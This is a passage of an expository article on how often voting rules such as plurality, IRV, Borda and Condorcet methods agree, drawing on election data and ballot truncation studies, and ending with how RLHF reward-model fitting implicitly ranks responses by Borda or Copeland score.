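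Tied ratings explain part of the result. Users could rate an artist from 0 to 100, but nearly 30% of the ratings were 0, about 24% were 90 and about 12% were 100. When a user gave several artists the same rating, Hansen put them in random order to apply plurality and Borda, but ignored the tie when comparing them head-to-head. A user who gave four artists 100 each therefore cast a plurality vote for one of them at random. Early test runs broke ties by the artists' identification numbers, which was even worse because the plurality winner was almost always the artist with the lowest number.

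Ties can't easily explain why Borda sometimes misses the Condorcet winner. Ordering tied artists at random gives each the same expected number of points from their comparison, so with 60,000 voters it favours neither. The main reason should be that another artist won some contests by larger margins.

Hansen also chose artists with very large audiences, which probably removed the minor candidates who make many public elections one-sided. Plurality misses about 39% of Condorcet winners in Hansen's elections, compared with about 7% in Calia and colleagues' political elections. The rate for other groups of popular artists could be quite different, because Hansen's elections overlap even more than the Netflix ones. Just 20 artists can form more than 61,566 groups of seven, so a few pairs of rival artists could account for thousands of the misses.

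## Why do the rules usually agree, and when do they part?

Voting rules usually agree because most real profiles have a Condorcet winner and most rules usually elect it. We can calculate a minimum rate of agreement from how often each of these is true.

### How much agreement a Condorcet winner guarantees

Suppose a Condorcet winner exists in a share *w* of profiles, and two rules elect it with efficiencies *e*₁ and *e*₂. As explained earlier, the rules can disagree in at most (1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *e*₂) of the profiles that have one, because they agree whenever both elect it. This gives a lower bound on their agreement across all profiles:

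agreement rate ≥ *w*(*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 1).

In the sports, music and city rankings that Boehmer and Schaar resampled, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner. When there was one, plurality and Borda each elected it 88% of the time, so both elected it at least 76% of the time. The two rules must therefore agree in at least 65% of all the elections (0.86 × 0.76), and they agreed in 74%.

The table applies the bound to these elections and to three other sources described earlier: Calia and colleagues' political elections, Hansen's musician ratings, and Bruns and Ichim's calculations for random tallies.

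| Profiles | Rules compared | *w* | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | Guaranteed agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, music and cities | Plurality, Borda | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 65% | 74% |
| Sports, music and cities | IRV, plurality with runoff | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 75% | 96% |
| Political elections | Plurality, IRV | 0.996 | 0.927 | 0.984 | 91% | 93% |
| Musician ratings | Plurality, Borda | 0.999 | 0.606 | 0.815 | 42% | not reported |
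| Random tallies, five candidates | Plurality, plurality with runoff | 0.753 | 0.614 | 0.832 | 34% | 67% |

The bound accounts for nearly all the agreement in the political elections, but it guarantees only 42% for the musician ratings, where the rules often miss the Condorcet winner.

### First places and whole rankings

Two rules can agree more often than the bound requires, either because both elect the same option instead of the Condorcet winner or because they agree when there is no Condorcet winner. In Boehmer and Schaar's elections, the first reason matters a lot for agreement between IRV and plurality with runoff, but little for agreement between plurality and Borda.

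When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality and Borda agreed in roughly 78% to 82% of these elections, barely above the 76% minimum possible given how often each rule missed that winner. This range comes from removing the elections without a Condorcet winner, where the two rules agreed 26% to 47% of the time. When one of these rules missed the Condorcet winner, the other picked that candidate more often than not. IRV and plurality with runoff missed the Condorcet winner at similar rates, 6% and 7%, but almost always in the same elections, so they agreed in about 98% of the elections that had one.

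Plurality, IRV and plurality with runoff can all reject an option if too few voters rank it first, while Borda can reject one that wins its head-to-head contests by small margins. IRV and plurality with runoff share a weakness, so their agreement is weak evidence that an option is a good choice. Agreement between IRV and Borda is stronger evidence because their weaknesses differ.

Random tallies also show how much it matters which part of the ranking a rule uses. With three candidates, as noted earlier, plurality elects 88% of Condorcet winners and Borda 91%. According to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), antiplurality, which uses only last places, elects 17/27 (63.0%). The best rule that awards fixed points for each position elects 92.5%, only slightly more than Borda. It also misses about three-fifths of the Condorcet winners that Borda misses.

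Plurality elects the Condorcet loser in 1/36 of these random elections. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* found, in calculations for 101 voters, that scoring rules do this less often the closer their points are to Borda's. But apart from Borda, no scoring rule is safer than another in every profile.

### The candidate IRV removes too early

With three candidates and no exact ties, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes.

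First suppose C has the fewest first places. Neither rival can have a majority of first places, because that rival would then beat C head-to-head. IRV therefore eliminates C.

Now suppose C does not have the fewest first places. If C has a majority, IRV elects C immediately. Otherwise it eliminates one rival, leaving C against the other. The final round counts each ballot for whichever of the two it ranks higher. This is the same as their head-to-head contest, which C wins by definition.

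The proof also works for truncated ballots if a ranked candidate counts as preferred to an unranked one in head-to-head comparisons. With four or more candidates, a Condorcet winner who reaches the final round still wins, but IRV may eliminate that candidate earlier, even if someone else had the fewest first-place votes at the start.

With three candidates, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first places and is eliminated first. Plurality then fails too, so the two rules must agree whenever plurality elects the Condorcet winner. For random tallies, this raises the guaranteed agreement from 79.7% to 82.6%. The actual agreement is 87.7%.

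The proof also shows why IRV rarely misses the Condorcet winner. IRV can miss only if that candidate has less than a third of the first places and still beats both rivals head-to-head. If C has 20% and the rivals have 40% each, C needs second places from more than three-quarters of each rival's supporters, and few candidates are that popular with two opposing camps.

On a left–right line, both rivals' supporters rank the centrist second, so the centrist is the Condorcet winner however few first places they have, as long as neither rival has a majority. IRV can still eliminate the centrist for having too few first places, which is called a centre squeeze. Burlington's ballots came close to this left–right pattern, since only 13% of those that gave a second choice among the last three candidates put Montroll last. McCune and Wilson see another centre squeeze in a 2021 city council election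 in Moab, Utah, where the Condorcet winner lost under IRV to the candidate who would have come last under Bucklin.

They also point out that in their simulations, Condorcet methods frequently elected the candidate with the fewest first places, and they doubt that voters would often accept such a winner. With three candidates, IRV and a Condorcet method disagree over a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first places, because IRV then eliminates the candidate the Condorcet method elects.

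### Close races, crowded fields and divided groups

When one option has a clear lead, different voting rules tend to elect it. Suppose 400 of 10,000 voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 9,600 divide equally among all six possible rankings. A leads B by 400 first places, 400 head-to-head votes and 400 Borda points, and plurality, IRV, Borda and every Condorcet method elect A. Without those 400 voters, every count is a tie, and a few extra ballots could make different rules pick different winners. This fits the finding that Baldwin and IRV disagreed mostly in close public elections.

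More options make disagreement more likely because a Condorcet winner has to beat more rivals, and because similar options split first-place votes. In an example from Levin and Nalebuff, three similar candidates share 70% of the vote equally and a fourth, very different candidate has 30%. Plurality elects the fourth candidate, who would lose badly to any of the others in a runoff.

In Maryland's 1966 Democratic primary for governor, George Mahoney, a conservative, won without a majority against two more liberal candidates. Many Democrats then voted for the Republican, Spiro Agnew, who became governor. Mahoney would plausibly have lost to either Democratic rival head-to-head, but this is only a guess because nobody collected rankings.

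Chance affects the result more when there are few voters. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of preferring A to B. With 30 voters, A wins the head-to-head contest about 64.5% of the time, ties 12.4% of the time and loses 23.1%. With 3,000 voters, A almost always wins. Having few voters affects first-place counts the most. In Boehmer and Schaar's elections, with 30 voters and 15 options, only about four options on average received any first places, so plurality could not distinguish among the other eleven or so.

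Small numbers also produce ties, which can look like disagreements between rules. Of the elections without a Condorcet winner, 37% had tied winners under Copeland, 31% under IRV, 16% under plurality and 3% under Borda. Plurality and IRV elected the same option in 50% of these elections after a fixed tie-break, but their sets of winners before the tie-break overlapped in 71%. Up to 21 percentage points of their disagreement may therefore come from the tie-break.

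In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2014) also found that the choice of rule matters more in small groups. They simulated elections with a statistical model designed to resemble real ones and compared 14 rules. Most paradoxes and ties were less common under two Condorcet methods, Black and Nanson, than under the other rules, especially with few voters. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Nanson's rule, a relative of Baldwin's, repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores.

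Divisions within a group matter most when the sides are evenly balanced. McCune and Wilson's simulations with complete ballots show this for elections in which IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score. The table compares the rates for two equal camps, mentioned earlier, with those for other electorates.

| Electorate | One issue | Two issues |
|---|---|---|
| One central group | 1.7% | 0.3% |
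| Two equal camps | 8.9% | 12.1% |
| Two camps, split 60–40 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

In a typical case with two equal camps of voters and one issue, two candidates compete for one camp while the third has the other to itself. The candidate closest to the centre is the Condorcet winner but is eliminated first, and the other candidate from the same side narrowly wins the final round. If the camps are split 60–40 in this model, the outcome is no more common than with a single central group when there is one issue, and hardly more common when there are two.

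### Does everyone see the options on the same line?

One well-known explanation for why Condorcet winners are so common is that preferences are *single-peaked*. That is, the options can be placed on a line so that, on each side of their favourite, every voter prefers nearer options to farther ones. Duncan Black showed that a Condorcet winner always exists under this condition.

The condition is very strict, because a given ordering of *m* options on a line allows only 2^(*m* − 1) rankings. That is 4 of the 6 possible rankings with three options, but only 256 of 362,880 with nine.

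Real profiles are almost never single-peaked. Only 79 of Boehmer and Schaar's 6,000 elections (1.3%) were, and 77 of those came from the rankings of fighters. In 78 of the 79, every voter had the same favourite, which guarantees a Condorcet winner whether or not the candidates can be ordered along a line.

Large electorates come no closer to fitting a single line. Boehmer and Schaar cite an analysis of two sets of ballots from Ireland's 2002 general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters. In both, more than 95% of voters would have to be left out for the rest to fit one. The ballots came much closer to fitting a two-dimensional map, but such a fit does not guarantee a Condorcet winner.

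The rules can disagree even on a line, as the centre squeeze shows. A line raises *w* in the bound to 1 but doesn't make either rule better at picking the Condorcet winner.

When preferences are single-peaked, with candidates arranged along a line, there is a limit to how unpopular an IRV winner can be. With three candidates and complete ballots, nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so more than half of voters rank one of the outer two last. That candidate loses both head-to-head contests, and IRV never elects a Condorcet loser. McCune and Wilson prove that IRV therefore cannot elect the candidate with the most last places when preferences are single-peaked. It can still elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score, as the one-issue simulations show.

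### Weaker forms of agreement

Several weaker conditions also rule out cycles. The economist Amartya Sen proposed one called value restriction. When every voter ranks all the options, it requires that no three voters rank any three options in a circle, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With an odd number of voters, this prevents majority cycles. Value restriction was more common than single-peakedness in Boehmer and Schaar's data, but only 383 of the 6,000 elections (6.4%) met it. In contrast, 86% had a Condorcet winner, so value restriction cannot explain most of the Condorcet winners.

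Mahajne and Volij (2017), in *Consensus and single-peakedness*, propose another condition that is weaker than single-peakedness. It prevents cycles and also ensures that the Condorcet winner is "socially acceptable", meaning that at least as many people rank it in the top half of the options as in the bottom half. A Condorcet winner can otherwise fail this test. Suppose two of five people rank C first, and the other three have these rankings:

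- A, B, C, D
- B, D, C, A
- D, A, C, B

C beats each rival by three votes to two, yet three of the five people rank C in the bottom half.

Real groups can come close to meeting conditions like these without meeting them exactly. Gehrlein and Lepelley's *Elections, Voting Rules and Paradoxical Outcomes* examines how the way voters form preferences can make paradoxes much less likely. With three candidates, for example, preferences are single-peaked if at least one candidate is never ranked last. The number of last places for the candidate who has the fewest is therefore a measure of how far a group is from single-peakedness.

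Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff instead considered how similar voters' preferences are. Their model allows any number of issues but assumes that voters' ideal positions form a single cluster that thins out smoothly in every direction, which excludes electorates split into two separate camps. They showed that no alternative can win more than about 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite position. An alternative could still beat that position with 55%, so the result does not guarantee a Condorcet winner or prevent cycles under ordinary majority rule.

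Levin and Nalebuff suggest that this work helps explain why seven rules picked the same winner in all 30 of their union elections. They argue that different rules make similar choices when voters' preferences are similar enough, and that the rule matters most when a group lacks consensus. They do not test whether the union members' preferences met Caplin and Nalebuff's condition.

Boehmer and Schaar's data fit the broader idea that similar rankings make voting rules agree. In the five datasets with the most similar rankings, about 96% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and when there was one, every rule elected it at least 95% of the time. Any two rules therefore agreed in at least 86% of elections. Similarity explains more of the agreement than single-peakedness does because it makes both the existence of a Condorcet winner and its election by the rules more likely. However, the voters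 in most of these datasets were successive weeks or days, so some of the similarity came from how the data were constructed.

The same data help explain why rules can agree on the winner but not on the full ranking. On average, two voters shared about 6.1 of their top eight options and the same number of their bottom eight, but only 5.3 of their middle eight. Two random rankings would share about 4.3 in each group. Voters agreed more about which options were good or bad than about which belonged in the middle, so the rules had less consistent information for ranking the middle options.

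### When the rules disagree, the choice can matter a lot

Most elections have the same winner under each rule, so an average over all elections can hide large differences between rules. In *Further Support for Ranking Candidates in Elections*, Gehrlein, Lepelley and Plassmann (2016) avoid this by comparing plurality, Borda and antiplurality only in three-candidate elections where each rule elects a different candidate. If such an election has a Condorcet winner, exactly one of the three rules elects it.

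They also consider how closely voters' preferences fit patterns such as a shared line. Plurality needs only each voter's favourite and antiplurality only the least favourite, but Borda needs the whole ranking. They conclude that asking voters for full rankings has a considerable benefit because it makes electing the Condorcet winner more likely. Their earlier work reached the same conclusion using theory and three sets of real rankings.

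The same approach shows that when plurality and IRV disagreed in Calia and colleagues' political elections, IRV usually elected the Condorcet winner. The two rules disagreed in only 31 of the 452 elections. Of the 450 Condorcet winners, IRV elected 443 and plurality elected 417. The difference of 26 must come from the 31 elections in which the rules disagreed, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner in at least 26 of those and plurality in at most two.

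Borda's record depends on which rules it is compared with. Gehrlein and Plassmann (2014), in *A comparison of theoretical and empirical evaluations of the Borda Compromise*, compared Borda with four other popular rules that are not Condorcet methods and found considerable support for always preferring Borda. Yet IRV elected the Condorcet winner more often than Borda did in both Calia and colleagues' political elections and Boehmer and Schaar's data. All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a good rule should elect the Condorcet winner, which a defender of Borda need not accept.

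Rare disagreements can also follow a consistent pattern. When IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner among three candidates, it always rejects someone with few first-choice votes and broad second-choice support. A group that votes repeatedly on similar options could reject the same kind of compromise every time.

The voting rule may also affect how many candidates run. Levin and Nalebuff point to Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality voting to produce two main parties because people don't want to waste votes on a third. Another rule might attract more candidates, and larger fields give rules more chances to pick different winners. Recounting IRV ballots under other rules therefore doesn't show how often the rules would disagree if the elections were held under Borda or a Condorcet method, because different candidates might run.

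## How much do incomplete ballots and counting choices change the measured rate?

Incomplete ballots usually make voting rules agree more often than complete ones would. If every voter ranks only one candidate, the rules can count only first places, so the plurality winner also gets the most Borda points, wins every head-to-head contest and leads every round of IRV. Many real ballots rank only one candidate, including 41.8% of those in Calia and colleagues' data.

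### How short ballots hide disagreement

Suppose that some voters in each group of the 100-ballot example rank all three options and the rest rank only their favourite. The table shows who wins if Borda gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none to unranked options.

| Share of voters who rank all three | Plurality | IRV | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | A | A | A |
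| 30% | A | A | C | C |
| 50% | A | B | C | C |
| 100% | A | B | C | C |

C's strength is in second-place rankings, which the shorter ballots don't record. IRV is the last rule to switch because B needs second choices from C's supporters, who prefer B to A by only 18 to 11.

McCune and Wilson found the same effect in real elections. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, they counted 26 Scottish elections in which the IRV winner came last under Bucklin using the ballots as cast, and 62 after filling in missing second choices. The American and Australian counts also rose.

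Their simulations suggest that voting rules can agree more often without electing better winners. With voters split into two equal camps on each of two issues, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12.1% of elections. That share fell to 0.3% when each voter had a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate and unranked candidates shared the remaining points. But the share of elections in which IRV elected the candidate farthest from the voters overall rose from 2.7% to 21.2%. Once some ballots were incomplete, Condorcet methods generally elected that candidate about as often as IRV did.

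### Three ways to score an unranked option

Short ballots can also create disagreements, because the Borda count needs some way to score the candidates a voter leaves out. Fox and Bruyns compare three methods, all of which give *n* points for first place and one point for last place on a complete ballot with *n* candidates.

- The **untreated** count gives ranked candidates their full points and unranked candidates nothing.
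- The **averaged** count also gives ranked candidates their full points, but splits the remaining points equally among the unranked candidates.
- The **modified** count scales the points to the length of the ballot. A voter who ranks *k* candidates gives *k* points to the first, one to the last of those ranked and nothing to the others.

With five candidates, a voter who ranks only three gives a total of 12 points under the untreated count, 15 under the averaged count and 6 under the modified count. A complete ballot gives 15 points under all three.

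The way incomplete ballots are counted can change the winner. Suppose six people rank only A, four rank only B, and five rank C first, B second and A third.

| Scoring | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 23 | 22 | 15 | A |
| Averaged | 29 | 31 | 30 | B |
| Modified | 11 | 14 | 15 | C |

A ballot that ranks only A gives A a lead of 3 points over each rival under the untreated count, 1.5 under the averaged count and 1 under the modified count. A has the most ballots that rank only one candidate, so A does best when those ballots carry the most weight. The points given for last place also matter, as they did in the APA's 2007 election. If the untreated count gave two points for first place, one for second and none for third, B would beat A by 13 to 12.

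The untreated count can elect the less popular of two candidates. In a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, 11,902 voters put Aguilar first and 11,358 put Thomas first. Thomas wins the untreated count by 30,286 points to 30,226 because more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the other candidate off their ballots. Aguilar wins under the other two counts and under any rule that elects the majority's choice.

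The averaged count can fail in a similar way. In a 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives, Sarah Vance had 52% of the first-place votes, and most of her supporters ranked nobody else. The averaged and modified counts both elect Louis Flora, while the untreated count elects Vance.

Fox and Bruyns also tested two versions that average the points for unranked candidates but widen the point gaps near the top of the ballot. The quadratic version makes each gap one point larger than the gap below it, and the exponential version doubles the points at each step up. The table shows how often each version failed in their 421 American elections. The first row covers the 228 elections with a majority winner, the second covers the 419 with a Condorcet winner, and the third covers the 396 with ten or fewer candidates.

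| Failure | Untreated | Averaged | Modified | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority winner loses | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| The Condorcet winner loses | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner | 3.3% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Voters could elect their favourite by ranking fewer candidates | 46.6% | 22.3% | 0% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
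| Voters could get a better result by moving a compromise candidate to first place | 10% | 13.8% | 20.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

All five versions of the Borda count elected the same candidate in 384 of the 421 elections (91%). Borda rarely misses the Condorcet winner under any version, but the rate roughly doubles between the exponential and the modified count. Calia and colleagues, who also gave unranked candidates no points, found a rate of 4.4% in political elections, close to the 4.8% for the untreated count.

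### What happens when voters can rank fewer candidates

Many places limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City five. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, took the ballots from 168 elections in PrefLib, cut them to every possible shorter length and reran IRV each time. The winner changed at some length in a quarter of the elections. Depending on the length, two different candidates could win in 41 elections, and three could win in one. The winner changed in 14% of the elections where the original ballot had at most five places and in 35% of those where it had more.

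That quarter includes ballots with a single place, on which IRV is the same as plurality, so some of these changes are disagreements between plurality and IRV. The collection also includes 87 elections from anonymous organisations, some with very few voters.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2024) examined each ballot length separately in a larger set of 1,171 elections. They excluded elections with a majority winner, where ballot length cannot matter, and elections where voters could not rank every candidate. Each row below covers only elections with enough candidates for the limit on ballot length to make a difference.

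| Places counted | Elections | IRV winner is the same as on full ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

Limiting ballots to three rankings rarely changes the IRV winner if voters keep the same top choices. Most of the elections studied were Scottish contests for several seats, which tend to be close when recounted for a single winner. In the 132 elections that actually filled one seat, shortening ballots to two or more rankings changed the winner only three times.

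Longer ballots also bring IRV closer to Condorcet methods. Among the 1,106 elections in which IRV elected the Condorcet winner at some ballot length, it did so 77% of the time when ballots had one place, 90% with two and 97% with three. The pattern has exceptions, such as a 2012 council election in North Ayrshire, where John Ferguson wins at every length from one to ten except nine, at which Joe Cullinane wins.

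Tomlinson and colleagues proved that with *k* candidates, as many as *k* − 1 of them can win at different ballot lengths. In the real elections they studied with many candidates, the number of different winners never came close to that limit, probably because most of these elections had only a few serious contenders.

The winners under other rules also depend on ballot length. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) simulated 100 voters ranking four candidates, then kept only each voter's top two choices. In the most varied electorates, Schulze, a Condorcet method, elected the true winner 72% of the time, and plurality with runoff did so 76% of the time. In the most similar electorates, both elected the true winner 97% of the time.

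### Guessing the missing rankings

Researchers can try to correct for truncated ballots by filling in the missing ranks, but the result depends heavily on how they guess. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) tested an extreme case in 1,070 multi-seat elections. In 745 of them (69.6%), a particular losing candidate would have won a seat if every voter who had left the candidate off had ranked that candidate next. The paper calls this possible but highly unlikely.

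More realistic guesses about the missing rankings change far fewer results. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examined 110 American contests and found that completing the ballots whose ranked candidates had all been eliminated would probably change three outcomes. One was New York City's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, in which Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes after more than 140,000 ballots had run out of candidates. Adams would almost certainly still win if those voters had the same preferences as voters in general, but Garcia would probably win if they resembled voters with the same first choice.

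Another of the three was the primary for Queens borough president, where Donovan Richards won under IRV and was the Condorcet winner. All five of Fox and Bruyns's Borda versions elect the runner-up, Elizabeth Crowley, who had 192 fewer first-place votes. Missing rankings can therefore matter in the same close elections where rules disagree, so truncation may affect the measured rate more than one would expect from three results in 110.

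Filling in incomplete ballots usually reveals more disagreement between voting rules, but not always. The IRV winner had the lowest Borda score in 57 of McCune and Wilson's Scottish elections when unranked candidates each got one point, as if ranked second. That number fell to 17 after they filled in the ballots. The one-point scoring had created most of the 57 cases by helping candidates whom voters had left off.

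Some researchers fill in incomplete rankings before they compare rules, while others delete incomplete records. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) completed partial votes and removed ties to get complete rankings. Leaving out tied ratings probably raised agreement in the Netflix elections, but it could lower it in a different dataset.

Treating unranked options as tied for last is also a guess. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) argues against it because someone may leave an option out without disliking it. Ignoring the missing comparisons only partly solves the problem, since an option that fewer people rank has fewer chances to win head-to-head contests, which lowers its Copeland score. This is a bias against little-known options, but its effect on the agreement rate is unclear.

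### Would people have voted the same way?

Most of the ballots come from IRV elections, so recounting them under plurality probably overstates how often the two rules would disagree in practice. In Pierce County, for example, many of Goings's supporters might have voted for McCarthy if they had only one vote each, and plurality could then have elected McCarthy, as IRV did. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) suggests that if people vote tactically more often under simple rules, voters under plurality and approval will pay more attention to who can win than voters under IRV.

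For Borda, the direction of the bias is unknown. In nearly half of Fox and Bruyns's elections, supporters of a losing candidate could have elected that candidate under the untreated count by shortening their ballots, though Fox and Bruyns point out that organising enough voters to do this would be hard. If all voters ranked only their favourite, Borda would become plurality, so the two rules would agree more often, but Borda might miss more Condorcet winners.

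IRV ballots are not always sincere either. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that some Minneapolis voters may use their three rankings on stronger candidates instead of their real favourites. This would probably make the rules agree more often by concentrating votes on the leading candidates.

Requiring voters to rank every candidate could lead some to fill in lower rankings arbitrarily. This would probably make Borda and plurality disagree more often, because lower rankings affect Borda but not plurality. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) notes that Australian elections can reject incomplete ballots, which some critics say forces people to lie about their preferences. However, most of the Australian elections in McCune and Wilson's data had many incomplete ballots.

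### Would the same candidates have run?

Recounts also keep the list of candidates fixed, even though another rule might attract more candidates and so produce more disagreement. But plurality tends to discourage similar candidates from running against each other, so recounting a crowded IRV election under plurality probably also exaggerates disagreement.

On the ballots as cast, the IRV winner came last under Bucklin in 26 of the original Scottish elections and in 16 of the versions condensed to one candidate per party. This is only rough, indirect evidence about who would run, because researchers removed the other candidates after people had voted.

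### Easy wins and ties

The measured rate falls as the share of one-sided elections in the sample rises. More than half of Fox and Bruyns's elections (228 of 421) had a majority winner. If plurality and IRV disagreed in 5% of all 421 elections, they would disagree in about 11% of those without a majority winner.

The choice of elections can greatly change the measured rate. Dickerson and colleagues' figures imply that IRV missed the Condorcet winner in 59 of the 1,158 elections that had one, or 5.1%, compared with 1.1% in Graham-Squire and McCune's American data. Both studies left out elections with a majority winner, so the gap must have another cause, probably that Dickerson and colleagues included many Scottish contests for several seats. Plurality and IRV disagreed in 23.9% of their elections, several times the usual rate for single-seat contests.

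Ties matter mainly in small groups. If two rules both produce a tie between A and B, breaking it by a fixed order of candidates makes them elect the same one. Separate coin tosses would make them disagree half the time. When only one rule produces a tie, either way of breaking it can create or hide a disagreement. Counting any overlap between the sets of tied winners as agreement gives the lowest rate of disagreement.

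## Which voting rule does training on pooled human comparisons follow?

The usual way of training a language model on human comparisons orders responses by Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. If developers replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training, the same method orders responses by Copeland score. Both results follow from one equation, but real training departs from its assumptions in several ways.

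### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and annotators compare pairs of them and say which they prefer. Developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt. They then adjust the language model to write higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

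Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response *i* to response *j* depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ:

chance that *i* beats *j* = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded judgments most likely.

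The method fits a single set of scores and treats disagreement as noise around them. If 60% of judgments favour one response, the fitted scores are the same whether every annotator is inconsistent or two camps consistently disagree. When there are two camps, the method is settling a conflict between people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers can adopt a voting rule this way even when they mean to stay neutral.

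### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count. They assumed unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of judgments that prefer *i* to *j*. The fit minimises a measure of error, and raising *r*ᵢ slightly changes that error at a rate equal to the sum, over every other response *j*, of σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) − *p*ᵢⱼ. At the best fit this rate is zero for every response, so

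sum over *j* of σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) = sum over *j* of *p*ᵢⱼ.

The right side adds up the shares of the vote that *i* wins against each rival, which is its Borda score divided by the number of people. The left side adds up the shares the model predicts. Each response's predicted total must be right, even if the model gets individual pairs wrong.

The order must match too. Comparing each response with itself adds ½ to both sides and makes the left side *F*(*r*ᵢ), where *F*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*ⱼ) over all responses. *F* is the same function for every response and always rises with *t*, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

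Sometimes there is no best fit. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for large scores. The penalty adds a term to *F* that also rises with *t*, so the responses are still in Borda order.

They checked the result on simulated preferences, and the learned scores closely matched the Borda count. They also used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of a real dataset, so that some comparisons favored the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and trained reward models on it. On 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful response, the model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. Training on both standards produced a compromise between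 them, but the experiment didn't test whether that compromise matched the Borda count.

### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people are asked for their favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

Red gets 5 votes against green and 2 against blue, for a Borda score of 7. Blue gets 3 votes against each of the other two colors, for a score of 6, and green has a score of 2. Red has the highest Borda score, although three of the five people put blue first.

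Solving the equation above gives fitted scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the model's predictions with what people said.

| Comparison | Share of people | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |

The model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. It fits three percentages with three scores, but only the differences between scores matter, so it cannot always match all three percentages. Fitting red's large lead over green means raising red's score or lowering green's, and the best overall fit puts red above blue.

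The penalty for moving away from the original model determines how strongly the trained model then favours red. In the standard version, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model names each colour a third of the time and β is 1, the trained model names red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. If β is 0.1, it names red about 95% of the time.

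Without green, blue would beat red three votes to two and get the higher score. Adding green changes the result even though nobody ranks it first and everyone prefers red to it.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If two of blue's three supporters falsely ranked green above red, red's score would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6.

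### When some pairs come up more often

If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, each term in the equation must be multiplied by the number of judgments on its pair. The function *F* then differs from one response to another, so the proof no longer holds. In the colour example, blue gets the highest score if people compare red with blue more than twice as often as they compare either colour with green.

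A version of the result still holds if both responses in each pair come at random from the same language model. The fit then ranks responses by their chance of beating another random response from that model, so common responses count for more as opponents. Red beats blue on this measure only if the model answers green more than 20% of the time. How often the model gives each answer can therefore change which colour wins, even if nobody's preferences change.

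The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes this weighted Borda count for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The chapter warns that real annotation may include too many long or controversial responses, and that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. In those cases, the Borda count is only a rough guide to what training does.

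### Training on majority labels

Blue wins instead if developers replace each pair's vote shares with a single label for the response that most people prefer. Every *p*ᵢⱼ is then 1 or 0, so the right side of the equation counts the head-to-head contests a response wins. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the fit orders responses by this count, their Copeland score. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none.

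Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) state this result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and call the method "Copeland RLHF". If every annotator provides a complete ranking, the method always gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner when there is one.

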